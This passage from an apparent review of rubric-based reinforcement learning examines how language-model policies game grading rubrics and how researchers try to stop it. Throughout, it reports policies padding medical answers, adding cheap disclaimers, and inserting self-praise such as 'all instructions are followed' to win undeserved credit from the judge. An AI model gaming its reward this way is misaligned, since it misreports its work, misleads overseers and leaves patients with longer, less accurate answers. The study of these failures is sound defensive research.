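However, the judges without the rubric still had criteria. Their instructions listed the first five dimensions in the table and required them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This is in effect a fixed rubric that penalises padding. The result shows that two reasonable standards rank the models differently, and the apparent size of the difference depends on how each standard is worded. In one comparison by Ryu and colleagues, changing the judge's instructions raised the same policy's win rate from 68.0% to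 84.8%. They didn't try the other instructions on the policy trained with the usual reward.

Factual correctness fell according to all three judges, and this is less a matter of taste than the fall in conciseness. Every preference in this comparison came from a model, so it would still be useful to know what patients or doctors think of the longer answers.

### Most criteria reward adding something

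Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from what the criteria reward. They had a model classify 12,956 medical criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% was on criteria that reward it for avoiding something, such as errors or invented details.

In a hypothetical example, a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine reward useful facts, and one requires the response to contain no false statements. A short answer with four useful facts and no false statements scores 0.5. A long answer with seven useful facts and three false statements scores 0.7. A model trained on these scores learns to write the long answer, because each additional fact can earn a point and the false statements together lose only one.

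This imbalance is easy to produce because anyone who knows the subject can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be wrong or tedious. Shan and Shao describe exploiting a rubric as a form of overfitting, in which the policy fits one list of criteria too closely.

During training, the share of criteria the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria about including something and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for criteria about avoiding something. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

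Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same question at different points in training to see whether longer answers scored higher. Responses that included more of the content the rubric required were usually longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how much of that content a response included. This suggests that the answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims, though a patient could still act on any of those errors.

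The pattern was weaker on HealthBench questions, where criteria for avoiding something carry 22.5% of the weight and the policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. This smaller drop fits the explanation, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways, and physicians rather than models wrote the HealthBench criteria.

### Longer answers score higher even without this training

A model can score higher by writing longer answers even if it wasn't trained on the rubric. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two recent models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to the same clinical cases. Both models' scores rose with length, as the median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 800 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max.

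Response length can also affect which of two leading models scores higher. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on HealthBench Professional with and without a correction that subtracts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000.

| Model | Uncorrected score | Score corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.36 | 59.08 |

The correction reverses the ranking of the two models. It isn't necessarily fairer, because it penalizes a needed warning as much as a repeated one.

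Judges can give longer answers higher scores without favoring length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, but two families of models had average scores of 0.868 and 0.875 even though one wrote answers more than twice as long as the other's. The judges were rewarding the criteria an answer covered. Training encourages a policy to write more only because the extra text may cover another criterion, and the rubric usually deducts little or nothing for text that doesn't.

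### Changing the reward to test the explanation

The evidence about weights is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once and never changed the balance of the criteria. Ryu and colleagues did change the balance, using the same medical questions and the same original model, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training judge. They used GPT-5.4 to compare each trained policy with the original model.

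| Training reward | Rubric score (%) | Wins against the original model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Usual rubric score | 35.7 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on criteria for avoiding something | 36.4 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added, against padding and errors | 37.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score combined with a check of every sentence | 32.5 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

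Raising the low weights helped much less than it should have if they were the whole problem. Many criteria for avoiding something name a particular fault, such as inventing eligibility rules for a treatment, so giving them more weight doesn't penalize repetition or errors they don't name. The two general criteria did cover those faults, but each was scored yes or no for the whole response, so a response that had already failed "every part is needed" lost no more points for further padding.

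The last reward in the table measures the share of sentences that are both correct and needed to meet some criterion, so every useless sentence lowers it. The large improvement supports the idea that the usual reward credits good additions without penalizing bad ones. It also suggests that the penalty has to grow with the amount of bad material, which changing a few weights doesn't achieve. Researchers disagree about whether adding up the criteria is part of the problem, and some change the criteria during training instead.

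One weakness of the test is that GPT-5.4 was instructed to look for errors and padding, which the new reward also targets. The new reward mostly prevented the drop in factual correctness seen with the usual rubric score, but it did not make the policy more accurate than the original model. The policy trained on the new reward was rated 4.81 for factual correctness, compared with 4.90 for the original model and 3.77 for the policy trained on the usual rubric score.

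### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Checking a training run with three leading models every 25 steps is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge, called the self-internalization gap. It is based on the idea that successful training should teach the policy to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it saw the rubric.

At each check, the policy receives a question together with its rubric and writes ten responses. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds each of these responses with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

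$$\text{gap} = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

The gap is averaged over tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time, so that long responses don't dominate. It is normally negative. If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11.

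Responses written with the rubric in view make a good target. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored them about 0.75 even before training, while the policy never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The original model could already meet most of the criteria when given the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both improve for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o-mini's score was highest at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. Across three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the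 training judge's peak.

The gap can't show what the rubric leaves out, because its target is a response written to satisfy that rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the gap kept improving until the end of the medical run, so a developer relying on it alone would have let the run continue, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

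## Does adding up the criteria cause the problem?

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their two-month-old baby has a fever. The most important advice in the reply is that a baby that young needs to see a doctor promptly. If this advice is one of ten equally weighted criteria, a response that omits it but meets the other nine, on things like fluids, clothing and thermometers, scores 0.9 out of 1. Under a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing the most important one, an effect called compensation.

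*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents compensation as a main reason why training on a rubric can make answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues instead attribute the decline to what rubrics leave out.

### What each criterion is worth to the policy

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy's response meets criterion *i*. If all the weights are positive, the expected score is

$$E[\text{score}] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

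A small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected score in proportion to the criterion's share of the total weight, regardless of how hard the criterion is or whether the response meets the others. The policy therefore gains most from the criteria it can improve on most easily. For example, reminding a patient to drink fluids takes no clinical reasoning, unlike correctly deciding how urgent the case is. This describes the incentive the score creates, but doesn't prove that training will favor the easier criteria.

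Adding up the criteria also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every criterion. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the responses that meet one criterion and 10% of those that don't, but 60% and 40% for a vaguer one. The gaps between these pass rates are 80 and 20 percentage points, so with equal weights, meeting the first criterion raises the expected total four times as much as meeting the second. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tried to correct this by equalising the gaps for one judge, but the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the correction magnified errors on criteria with small gaps.

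A conjunctive rule limits compensation by putting criteria into groups and counting a group only if the response complies with everything in it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group *k*, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't. For a penalty criterion, complying means avoiding the fault. If the policy complies with each criterion independently, with probability $p_i$, the value of improving criterion *i* becomes

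$$\frac{\partial E[\text{score}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

An improvement on one criterion now counts only to the extent that the response is likely to meet the other criteria in the group. The table shows this for three equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Value of improving it under a sum | Value of improving it in one group |
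|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Under the sum, raising the chance of meeting a criterion by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the expected score, whether the criterion is hard or easy. In the group, the same increase adds 0.081 for the hard criterion (from 0.3 to 0.4) but only 0.027 for an easy one (from 0.9 to 1).

### Higher coverage, worse medical answers

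*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether compensation does harm in practice by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical questions and criteria from RubricHub, using the usual weighted sum. It then scored the model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set is specific to each conversation and resembles the training criteria; the score on it is called coverage. The second, held-out set is the physicians' consensus criteria.

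Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the held-out criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the held-out score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In repeat runs of the smaller model, most of the drop came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when the held-out score fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both sets of criteria. It agrees with physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians agree with one another, scoring 0.62 against their 0.65 on HealthBench's test of graders. But the size of the drop on the held-out criteria depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8.2 with a model from the same family as the training judge.

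One user in the test wrote only, "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum produced a 10,890-character reply that failed both held-out criteria for the case. The first required the reply to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. The second required it to ask for missing information that could affect the decision, or to give advice for the likely situations. A policy trained with ProRubric, the study's own method, produced a 5,277-character reply that met both criteria.

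### Changing the aggregation but not the criteria

ProRubric has a model sort each question's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. Each description ends in a failure clause, which names a fault that makes the whole group fail. The judge then gives one yes/no verdict per group. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the model sorted 32 criteria into four groups covering urgency, possible causes, tests and communication. The urgency group fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent.

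ProRubric changes both the wording and the aggregation, so its results can't show which change helped. The researchers therefore also trained policies on the original wording.

| Training reward | Held-out criteria | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
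| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost on the held-out criteria, or about a third. Scoring the list as a whole recovered 10.7 points, nearly 40%. Gunjal and colleagues also tried this method, which they call implicit aggregation.

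Requiring a response to meet every criterion can't be essential, because whole-list scoring doesn't require it. A version of ProRubric that gave each group partial credit did about as well as the strict version, scoring 36.3 on the held-out criteria. None of these rewards gives points for a criterion by itself, so the judge can make more than a small deduction for a missing referral.

Changing the weights didn't have this effect. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical and gave no weight to criteria that were about formatting or repeated other criteria, but the held-out score stayed at about 25.

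Length seems to explain only a small part of the drop in score. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 points. The partial-credit version's answers averaged 11,500 characters, almost as long as those under the weighted sum, yet scored 10 points higher. But even with the shorter limit, answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so that test doesn't show what would happen if training kept them short.

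Another set of runs, which added a penalty for moving away from the original model, comes closer to that test. A strong penalty brought the weighted-sum policy's held-out score back to 49.3 and its answers down to 4,100 characters, but coverage was only 28.4, so the policy had learned little. With a milder penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on the held-out criteria and 30.5 on coverage, with answers of 4,900 characters. Under the same penalty, the weighted-sum policy scored 27.9 on the held-out criteria and 27.7 on coverage, and its answers still ran to 12,300 characters. A developer might well prefer the mildly penalised ProRubric policy to the unpenalised one, which gained 4.5 points of coverage but lost 11.2 on the held-out criteria.

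The data don't seem to cause the problem either. After training to imitate sample responses from RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric, the model scored 66.3 on the held-out criteria, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Imitation was therefore the better way to train for medical conversations in this study. However, it lowered the model's score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, by 5.7 points, whereas ProRubric barely lowered it.

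### Edits that show the incentive before training

The researchers also looked for the incentive without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how much each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
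| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed each reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little. Under the weighted sum, a policy can gain 7.3 points by naming something relevant, and it loses almost nothing by dropping the most important advice. Grouping the criteria removes the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric's failure clauses penalize the needless test.

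The last row fits the case for grouping less well. If a group counts only when everything in it holds, deleting the key recommendation should lower the score a lot, yet the largest drop is 2.2 points. One possible reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group, and a conjunctive rule doesn't penalise making a failed group worse.

### Why ProRubric still falls short

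ProRubric scored 36.8 on the held-out criteria, well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model has low coverage, and the researchers say it scores well on these criteria partly because its answers are conservative. Judges who saw no rubric disagreed about which model was better. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

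*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to high scores in one group of criteria making up for low scores in another. The groups' scores are still added together, so a policy can raise its total by adding material that completes another group. Its answers are still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

One of the study's controls doesn't fit this explanation well. Merging all the groups into one left nothing to add up, but the held-out score was 36.9 and the answers averaged 9,600 characters, both almost the same as before. That policy may have had too little signal to learn well. But an all-or-nothing verdict also doesn't reward a policy for leaving out unnecessary material unless a requirement rules it out. So at least part of the remaining loss seems to come from a missing criterion.

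### Where the effect is weaker or absent

The researchers repeated the comparison in other fields, using four general criteria on 200 prompts per field. The criteria were whether a response dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, avoided unnecessary material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Field | Untrained model's score | Change with the weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
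|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, much as in medicine, scoring the original list of criteria as a whole worked nearly as well as ProRubric. In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring the list as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the new wording mattered too.

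Science criteria often require a derivation, such as calculating the minimum energy for a reaction, so mentioning the right term isn't enough. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers. Adding correct but unrequested material still raised the reward by an average of 10.8 points, which created an incentive for longer answers.

It is unclear whether the science answers got worse overall. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the weighted-sum policy in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs with a clear winner. The policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges seem to weight those qualities differently.

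On writing tasks, training with the weighted sum improved the answers, and both judges nearly always preferred them to the untrained model's. The researchers don't know why, though the policy may work new material into a text instead of appending it. The weighted sum also did better on ResearchQA, which rewards thorough coverage of research literature. It scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1, partly because ProRubric sometimes left out niche cases.

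### Missing criteria or the wrong sum?

The two accounts explain different failures. A missing criterion explains why a policy can add a needless test or repeat itself without losing points. Compensation explains why it can neglect a criterion that is in the rubric, and why the held-out score rose when only the aggregation changed. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same weighted sum throughout, so we can't tell from their results how much of the decline came from adding up the criteria.

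*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested both by adding one criterion to every rubric. The new criterion required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table gives the scores on the held-out criteria.

| Aggregation | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

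Adding the criterion raised the weighted-sum policy's score by 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. Using it with ProRubric raised the score by 17.1 points over the plain weighted sum. Both the missing criterion and the weighted sum therefore seem to contribute to the problem, but the score with both changes was still below the untrained model's 54.1.

These gains may overstate how much the added criterion helps, because it covers nearly the same things as the held-out criteria. The training judge also treated it largely as a penalty for extra material. The judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, 81.7% after the researchers added terms from the rubric, and only 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence. The two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added helped much less.

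Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, address a related fault, in which one criterion should count only if another holds. For example, a legal answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong. They keep the sum but reduce the dependent criterion's score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = p\,[\,r + (1 - r)\lambda\,]$$

The judge scores the use of evidence as *p* and factual accuracy as *r*, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the facts are wrong. With *p* = 0.9, *r* = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, the adjusted score is 0.32, compared with 0.9 in a plain sum and 0 under a strict rule.

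With Qwen2.5-7B, this softer rule averaged 72.6 across tests in medicine, writing and law, compared with 66.4 for the plain sum. Writing the conditions into the criteria and using the plain sum gave 69.9, so clearer wording produced about half the gain. Lv and colleagues note that no such rule can make up for a criterion that the rubric omits.

How the criteria are combined may matter less when no model is trained on the score. *From Structure to Validity* kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent gain from changing the weights or adding up criteria in a hierarchy. This doesn't conflict with the training results, because the scoring rule can't change responses that are already written.

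### What strict rules cost

A strict rule can leave a policy with little to learn from. Suppose the policy has a 0.1 chance of meeting each of three criteria. Raising the chance of meeting one of them increases the expected reward by 0.33 times as much under a sum, but by only 0.01 times as much in a single group, where all three must be met. Most responses then score zero, and when every response in a set does, the policy learns nothing from training that compares each response with the set's average. When ProRubric used a single group of criteria, about two thirds of the sets of responses had identical rewards. In the retrieval task of *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), only 6.5% of sets had any difference in reward when the reward was hit-or-miss.

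A summed score still separates a poor answer from a partly good one. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives this as a reason for partial credit, particularly early in training when few answers are complete. It adds that independent judge errors tend to average out across criteria.

Under a strict rule, a response can lose the credit for a whole group of criteria because of one wrong verdict. The trained judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) was right on 95.0% of criteria, but it got every criterion right in only 87.3% of cases, which had about three criteria each. If errors were independent, a judge with 95% accuracy would get all the criteria in a group of eight right about 66% of the time. Medical schools face a similar problem when students must pass several exams separately. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*,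 Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) studied three such exams. Each had a reliability above 0.75, but the accuracy of the combined pass/fail decision was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Errors in the other direction can give a response credit for a group of criteria it failed. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group, so separate errors don't compound, but the judge has to notice any missing part. Runs by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that judges often overlook such gaps.

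Direct comparisons of strict rules and sums have had mixed results. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a policy rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1 on following complex instructions, while one rewarded for the share of criteria it met scored 53.6. That test also counts a response only if it meets every criterion, so it favours a policy trained the same way. Lv and colleagues found the reverse, with strict gating averaging 64.0 and the plain sum 66.4. They suggest that strict gating discarded valid partial credit when the judge made mistakes.

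*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that strict rules did worse than a simple sum. Across six tests of chat, writing and science, Qwen3-8B averaged 58.0 with an equally weighted sum, 54.0 with a reward that emphasised the weakest criterion, and 53.7 with one that let certain failures veto the score. The sum also beat both rules on two other models.

The paper's own method still adds up the criteria but, for each set of responses, shifts weight towards those that even the best responses don't satisfy. It multiplies each weight by roughly the square of the room for improvement. If the best responses earned 30%, 90% and 90% of the available marks on three equally weighted criteria, the first would get about 96% of the total weight. With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.0.

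## Can changing the criteria during training prevent gaming?

Rubric writers can list only the faults they foresee, and a policy can develop new ones during training. Suppose a rubric for travel advice requires a response to explain the visa rules. Early in training, responses either explain the rules or leave them out. Later, the policy may learn to write only "I have checked all visa requirements", which the judge accepts as an explanation. The rubric writers had no reason to forbid that sentence, because no response contained it when they wrote the rubric.

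*CARE* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a rubric fails. Either a criterion has a loophole and someone has to rewrite the criterion, or no criterion covers the new behaviour and someone has to add one.

A rubric can also stop separating better responses from worse ones. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), by step 600, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the policy could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts. Some of the marks were probably undeserved, because the policy's responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user wanted.

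### Adding criteria against known tricks

The simplest change is to add a criterion that forbids a trick once someone has noticed it. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, the policy added sentences that could mislead the judge, such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One forbids oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete response whose last sentence isn't cut off.

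They report that this fully solved the problem, but they support the claim with example responses and give no count of how often the trick appeared before and after. The policy's score on human-written rubrics rose from 51.4 to 58.1, but that gain comes from the whole training method.

The scoring rule may have helped, too. The policy earned a reward only if it met every criterion, so one sentence of self-praise could eliminate the entire reward. With a weighted sum, credit on other criteria could make up for the loss.

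Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) also found self-praise in their training runs for *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a response that calls its own advice "the most relevant", a claim that often convinces the judge. A general ban on self-praise can catch this, but not a trick that works on only one prompt, such as the sentence about visas.

### Looking for loopholes before training

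Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the tricks before the policy does. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model has written for one prompt, then repeats two steps:

1. An attacking model writes a response that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the response gets full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect.
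2. Another model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer is Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks, so the revised rubric also checks the location. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row bring no accepted revision. PReMISE used a similar cycle of attack and repair on general criteria, while RubricArmor repairs the list of criteria for each prompt.

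Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested whether a judge using the repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses. Average accuracy over nine sets of pairs was 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was lower when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing responses that contained them (71.7%), and when it wrote responses without trying to include a defect (72.8%). The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain didn't come from adding more criteria.

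They then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts and had GPT-4.1 judge the results. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On Qwen2.5-7B, its plain win rates were slightly below the best rival's, but its win rates were higher after a correction for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less gaming, since padding is a common way to game a rubric. Comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's during training would be a more direct test, but the study doesn't do this.

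The method finds only the defects that its attacker can expose and its quality judge can recognise. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so an error that this model can't detect could pass through every stage. Wrongly confirming a defect could also add a bad criterion to the rubric.

### Hiding some of the criteria at each step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric as written but ignore a random part of it at each training step. They argue that an unchanging list gives the policy a target that stays the same. If thousands of rubrics include "well organised", a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary earns that credit every time, whatever the content. If the criterion counts only half the time, the summary earns credit less reliably.

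The reward is the usual weighted average over the criteria that remain:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the program keeps criterion *k* and 0 if the program hides it. The program always keeps at least three criteria. It uses the same selection for all 16 responses to a prompt, because comparing them would otherwise be unfair. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

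Hiding criteria at random makes some leads less dependable, although it doesn't change which responses score higher on average before the training algorithm rescales the scores. Suppose one response is 6 points ahead because of a single criterion worth 6, and another is 6 points ahead because of six criteria worth 1 each. If the program hides each criterion half the time, both are ahead by 3 points on average, but the first lead is always either 6 or 0, while the second is usually between 2 and 4. The policy should therefore learn more slowly from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from a broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition behind the method and don't claim to have shown that it caused their results.

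To measure gaming, they scored the policy every 20 steps with two judges. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was the stronger one. The test prompts and their criteria played no part in training. Besides the stronger judge's score, the study reports two measures:

- The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's score.
- The overclaimed share is the percentage of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge marks as missed.

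The gap between the two judges' pass rates is usually close to the overclaiming rate, because the training judge rarely rejects a criterion that the stronger judge passes. At step 600 of the medical run without dropout, the training judge passed 87.7% of the criteria with positive weights and the stronger judge passed 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. That equals the 41.5% of criteria that the training judge overclaimed minus the 2.5% that it wrongly rejected.

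A large gap between the two judges' scores doesn't prove gaming, since the training judge may be lenient. But constant leniency can't make one judge's score rise while the other's falls. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. This comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that the stronger judge also makes errors that change as the policy changes.

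The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest policy, Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Criteria hidden | Stronger judge's score (%) | Gap (points) | Overclaimed share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (HealthBench-Hard) | None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medicine (HealthBench-Hard) | About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| Medicine (HealthBench-Hard) | About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Science (ResearchQA) | None | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
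| Science (ResearchQA) | About 30% | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| Science (ResearchQA) | About 50% | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Dropout reduced gaming, but much remained. Even in the best science run, the training judge overclaimed nearly three criteria in ten, and the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar, at 69.8% and 67.5%, so stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better science policy than training with dropout until step 600. Finding the peak requires a stronger judge or a substitute such as the self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed.

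The medical gain of about 2 points could be chance. The researchers ran nearly every set-up only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria hidden. The stronger judge's average score differed by 3.1 points between those two runs (23.1% and 26.2%). The science gain of 7 points is less likely to be chance.

Redundant criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and the program hides each half the time, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides the whole group at once. In six comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than hiding criteria separately. But the largest gain came from the set-up with repeated runs, where hiding criteria separately had scored higher in the earlier pair of runs.

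Hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than hiding none, possibly because the remaining criteria were too few to represent good quality. Hiding criteria also cannot make training penalise a fault that the rubric never mentions.

### Adding criteria from the policy's own responses

Online Rubrics Elicitation, which Rezaei and colleagues tested, is meant to find such faults as they appear by comparing the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version. Before each update, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses for each prompt and writes new criteria, leaving about eight after it merges duplicates. These criteria apply only to that update, and the next round starts from the original rubric.

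Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason to add criteria. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the training update that a complete rubric would produce and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the update from the existing one. Then

$$\| g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \| \le C \sum_{i \in \text{missing}} |w_i|$$

where *C* depends on the policy and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit on the error. The result assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly and that the new criterion belongs in a complete rubric, so it doesn't cover the harm from adding a bad one.

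They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday prompts and tested it on new prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the answers against human-written criteria. They also tested it on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Training reward | Score on human-written criteria | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Win rate corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
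| None (original model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| The same, plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| The same, plus criteria from comparisons with the original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| The same, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

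Training on the human-written rubric alone raised the plain win rate by 16.4 points but left the length-corrected rate unchanged, so the gain seems to have come from longer answers. Adding criteria drawn from comparisons with the previous step raised the plain rate by another 8.6 points and the length-corrected rate by 2.4 points, which is the better measure of how much the answers improved.

Fixed general requirements, which other researchers had proposed to protect against gaming, lowered the score on human-written criteria. On expert science and mathematics prompts, they raised the score slightly, from 39.2 to 39.7, while the online criteria raised it to about 41.5.

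This is a reasonably independent test, because the judge and the criteria differ from those used in training. But Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure how often the policy earned undeserved credit. Some of the new criteria target gaming, such as one against listing too many details, while others reward practical advice or clear reasoning. The gains may therefore come as much from describing a good answer more fully as from preventing gaming.

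### Replacing criteria as a research agent improves

A set of criteria that keeps growing takes more and more compute to score, so Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) discard criteria as well as add them in *DR Tulu*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. For most prompts, a model first searches for relevant documents and uses them to write criteria that remain throughout training.

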